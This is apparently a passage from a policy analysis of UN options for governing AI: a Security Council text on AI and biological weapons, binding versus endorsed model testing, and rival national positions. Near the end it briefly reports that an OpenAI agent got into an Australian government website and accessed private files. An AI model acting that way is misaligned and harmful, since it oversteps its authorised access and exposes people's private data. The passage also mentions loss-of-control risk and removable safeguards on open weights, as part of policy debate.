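The politics look manageable too. No permanent member defends bioterrorism, and Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of AI. But Russia could try to bring its allegations about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine into the negotiations. In November 2022 it asked the Council to investigate them. Only China supported the request, and the United States, Britain and France voted against it.

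Paragraph 2 would add the most to existing law, and it is much less likely to survive. It would bind American and Chinese companies, including organizations that publish their models' weights. People who download those weights can remove the safeguards, so a duty to keep safeguards "effective", read strictly, might forbid publishing the weights at all. Fu Cong asked the Council to promote open-source AI, so China would probably want to delete the paragraph or limit it to models that companies run themselves. The United States would have to accept the sort of constraint that Kratsios had just rejected.

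Somebody would also have to decide which systems can give "substantial help". Only a few governments can test for this, so the rest would depend on the developer or a foreign institute. The three-year limit reduces the danger of an outdated rule, because any permanent member could let the paragraph lapse, but a member could also let a good rule lapse.

The most likely compromise is to drop paragraph 2, much as the sponsors of resolution 1540 dropped interdiction to win over China. The Council could then announce a unanimous agreement on AI and biological weapons that imposes almost no new duties on AI companies.

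### Mandatory testing, by order and by endorsement

Rules requiring developers to test models before release would do more to address loss of control, which the executives and Bengio told the Council was a main danger. Bengio wants a licensing system for frontier AI. The table compares a binding Council decision with an endorsement by the Council or the Assembly.

| Condition | Binding decision | Endorsement |
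|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of duty | No: it regulates lawful companies, mostly in two permanent members | Partly: the UN did this for FATF, but no agreed testing standard exists yet |
| No veto | Very unlikely while the United States holds its present position | Likely to fail in the Council; the Assembly has no veto |
| States can comply | Few have developers or testers; the rest could recognize foreign tests | Each state can adopt the standard when it is ready |
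| Checks and pressure | States would still need cloud or market rules to enforce it | States that choose to could apply the same rules |
| Timely revision | Needs the Council or a committee | The standard's authors can revise it |
| Tolerable side effects | Testing costs could shut out small and open-weight developers | Fewer legal duties, but companies may still leave markets they find too costly |

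An endorsement would meet most of these conditions more easily because it requires less. But FATF's record suggests that it would achieve little by itself, since most states adopted FATF's rules under other pressure. It would be more promising for evaluators from a few countries to agree on tests first, and for a large market such as the EU to refuse models that have not passed them. A UN text could then encourage other states to recognize the results. Altman asked for common standards to measure models' capabilities and assess their risks, so at least some developers would welcome that work.

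Even then, most states would see the tests only after others had settled them. Drafters who wanted support in the Assembly would be wise to invite some importing countries while the text could still change.

### The rival positions

Many governments would rather have every country help write the rules from the start. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Including them is partly a matter of fairness, but it also has practical benefits. People in Kinshasa will notice failures in local languages and services that testers in London miss. Governments that helped write a rule are also less likely to try to replace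 it later, as outsiders did with the OECD's tax rules. The UN already has a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue where this work could begin.

States would find it difficult to agree on universal rules. The Russian draft on AI governance divided the Assembly's economic committee, although it left out military uses. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian diplomat said the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" dictating to them. A universal text that satisfied both sides would probably contain principles and money for training, but few limits on developers.

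Others would keep the group small permanently. Two countries host most of the leading developers, so a deal between Washington and Beijing could cover more of the risk than a treaty among 190 states without them. The two could share secrets and amend the terms without waiting for anyone else. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* reported that, before their September summit, they discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. IPS Journal adds that the Basel Committee of bank supervisors works because its members do similar jobs at home. AI has no equivalent officials, which is a reason to start with the few countries that have expert institutes.

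This argument is strong when applied to controls on training the largest models, but weaker when applied to harm that crosses borders. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and accessed private files, and Australia would not be part of a two-country arrangement. As training becomes cheaper, dangerous models may also come from countries outside the deal.

The American government does not want a new international regulator. Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and he has a point, because governments know little about which tests predict harm. A bad national law is also easier to repeal than a Council decision whose repeal any permanent member can veto, and countries that try different laws can learn from one another's mistakes. On this view, the UN should help states build expertise and leave the rules to parliaments.

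But national laws cannot protect a country from a model that developers train and run somewhere else. Australia can punish a break-in after it happens, but it cannot order tests inside a laboratory in San Francisco. For that, it has to rely on American law, a promise from the company or an agreement with the United States. In 2023, Ho and colleagues made the more general point that national regulation may fail to manage AI's risks even within a country's own borders.
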